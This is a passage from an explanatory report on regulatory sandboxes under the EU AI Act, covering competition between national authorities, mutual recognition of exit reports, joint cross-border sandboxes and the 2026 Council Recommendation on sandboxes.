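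This is still a prediction, since companies have had little choice of sandboxes so far. Ahern points to the EU's data protection law, which national authorities have applied differently. She also suggests that companies could favour authorities with a reputation for being friendly to technology.

Some competition between authorities would be useful. A company that goes abroad because another authority answers faster and understands hiring software has made a sensible choice, and its home authority may try to improve. But an efficient sandbox and a lax one can look alike from outside, because both attract applicants and finish projects quickly. Outsiders could tell them apart more easily if every authority published how many projects it had suspended or changed, and if market surveillance authorities reported how often they later found faults in systems from each sandbox.

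### What common rules can fix

The Implementing Regulation applies to every sandbox under the AI Act, so authorities must all use the same basic selection criteria. Under the recitals, they should also use templates from the European AI Board, adjusting them only when a project strictly requires it and without creating more paperwork. A company that has read one country's application form should therefore be able to understand another's.

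Officials can use the same template and still reach different conclusions. Two authorities could fill in the same form for Sifter, but one might advise that a recruiter must read every application before rejecting it, while the other might advise that checking a sample is enough. The AI Act is meant to harmonise the rules fully, so that countries neither add requirements nor leave any out. Ahern expects that authorities without clear guidance could do both.

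The Board is supposed to catch such differences by helping authorities share information. But when exit reports stay confidential, the Board may have only brief annual summaries to compare. Authorities could still send it the legal question and their answer without naming the company. Officials in the second country would then at least know they disagreed with the first.

Language is another obstacle. An authority that publishes an exit report should use at least one official EU language of its choice, and the recitals encourage authorities to include a widely understood one. If Latvia published its report on a hiring tool only in Latvian, a Portuguese official using machine translation might miss a distinction that matters in employment law.

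Because of mutual recognition, Sifter needs a place in only one sandbox, which saves a small company a lot of work. But other authorities have to give a careless exit report the same initial consideration as a thorough one. Mutual recognition will work better if the report describes the test in enough detail for another authority to judge how well the test was done.

The recitals also call on the Board and the Commission to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly through an independent body. The evaluation should cover both the sandboxes' impact and how well the authorities ran them. It could supply some of the missing evidence on whether AI sandboxes make products safer, provided the authorities collect comparable data from the first projects onward.

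### Sharing a sandbox

A member state can set up a sandbox jointly with other countries instead of running its own, as long as the joint sandbox serves its companies as well as a national one would. The recitals encourage this and suggest that the authorities sign an agreement such as a memorandum of understanding.

Small countries could save a lot by sharing a sandbox. If Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania each needed five kinds of specialist and hired their own, they would need 15 people, and some might wait months for a suitable project. A joint sandbox could start with five and hire more as applications came in. As of June 2025, however, Ahern had found no sign that any country was planning one.

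Sharing could also produce better tests, an opportunity the FCA did not have because it supervised only one country. Ten employers like the logistics company, in several countries, could supply the nearly 2,900 applicants needed to compare Sifter's results for men and women. The authorities would have to use the same method and check each country's results separately, because a tool might be fair to women in Spanish but not in Polish.

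Experience from finance suggests cross-border testing is hard to organise. The Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of regulators, ran cross-border trials in which only two of the 38 applicants reached live testing. Ahern also sees few encouraging precedents for financial sandboxes that cover several countries.

One possible reason is that every additional regulator is another chance of rejection. If three regulators each accepted a third of applicants, as the FCA did in its cohort years, and decided independently, one applicant in 27 would satisfy all three. Real regulators look for similar qualities, so more applicants than that will satisfy all three. A joint AI sandbox can avoid this problem by having one application and one decision.

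Cross-border advice has been easier to arrange. The European Blockchain Sandbox, an EU scheme for projects using shared databases and related technologies, arranged dialogues between companies and regulators from different countries. It held 20 a year between 2023 and 2026, according to Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice*, an announcement involving one of the organisations that worked on the scheme. The dialogues covered data protection, cybersecurity, financial law and the AI Act.

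These dialogues show that authorities from several countries can regularly discuss one company's legal problems, but not that they could supervise a test together, which would also require them to agree who can stop it and who investigates a complaint. A joint AI sandbox could reasonably begin with advice and tests on old data, and add live tests once the authorities settle those questions.

### The Council Recommendation

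The EU is also trying to coordinate sandboxes outside AI. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed the non-binding Council Recommendation on sandboxes together with the European Innovation Act, a separate proposal to help innovative companies grow. The member states had agreed on the recommendation by early December.

The text sets out minimum elements for national sandboxes, including clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable and how participants bring a product to market afterwards. Authorities should have a procedure for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm. The Brussels Times reports that, for cross-border sandboxes, countries should agree how to permit the experiment and how to divide responsibility between their authorities. Countries running a joint AI sandbox would also have to answer these questions.

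The recommendation allows temporary exemptions, but these will not let AI authorities waive the AI Act. The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), describes the recommendation as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, and the AI Act already has its own sandbox rules.

A national sandbox could help an AI company with national law. Suppose a national rule requires a nurse to answer every call to a medical helpline, and a company wants to test an AI system that takes the first call. The national sandbox could suspend that rule for three months, if the country's law allowed it, while the AI sandbox dealt with the AI Act. The company would then work with two sets of officials and perhaps follow two plans, unless the authorities combined them.

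If several countries suspended the nurse rule and callers were just as safe, their governments would have a reason to repeal it. Divissenko sees this kind of bottom-up simplification in the proposal, which he thinks could also build a shared European culture of innovation.

Governments would need good evidence before repealing such a rule. A short test could easily miss a rare danger, and a government keen to cut regulation might treat the absence of accidents as proof that the rule is unnecessary. The recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results. If several countries tested the same exemption and pooled their data, they would be more likely to notice the danger before they changed the law.
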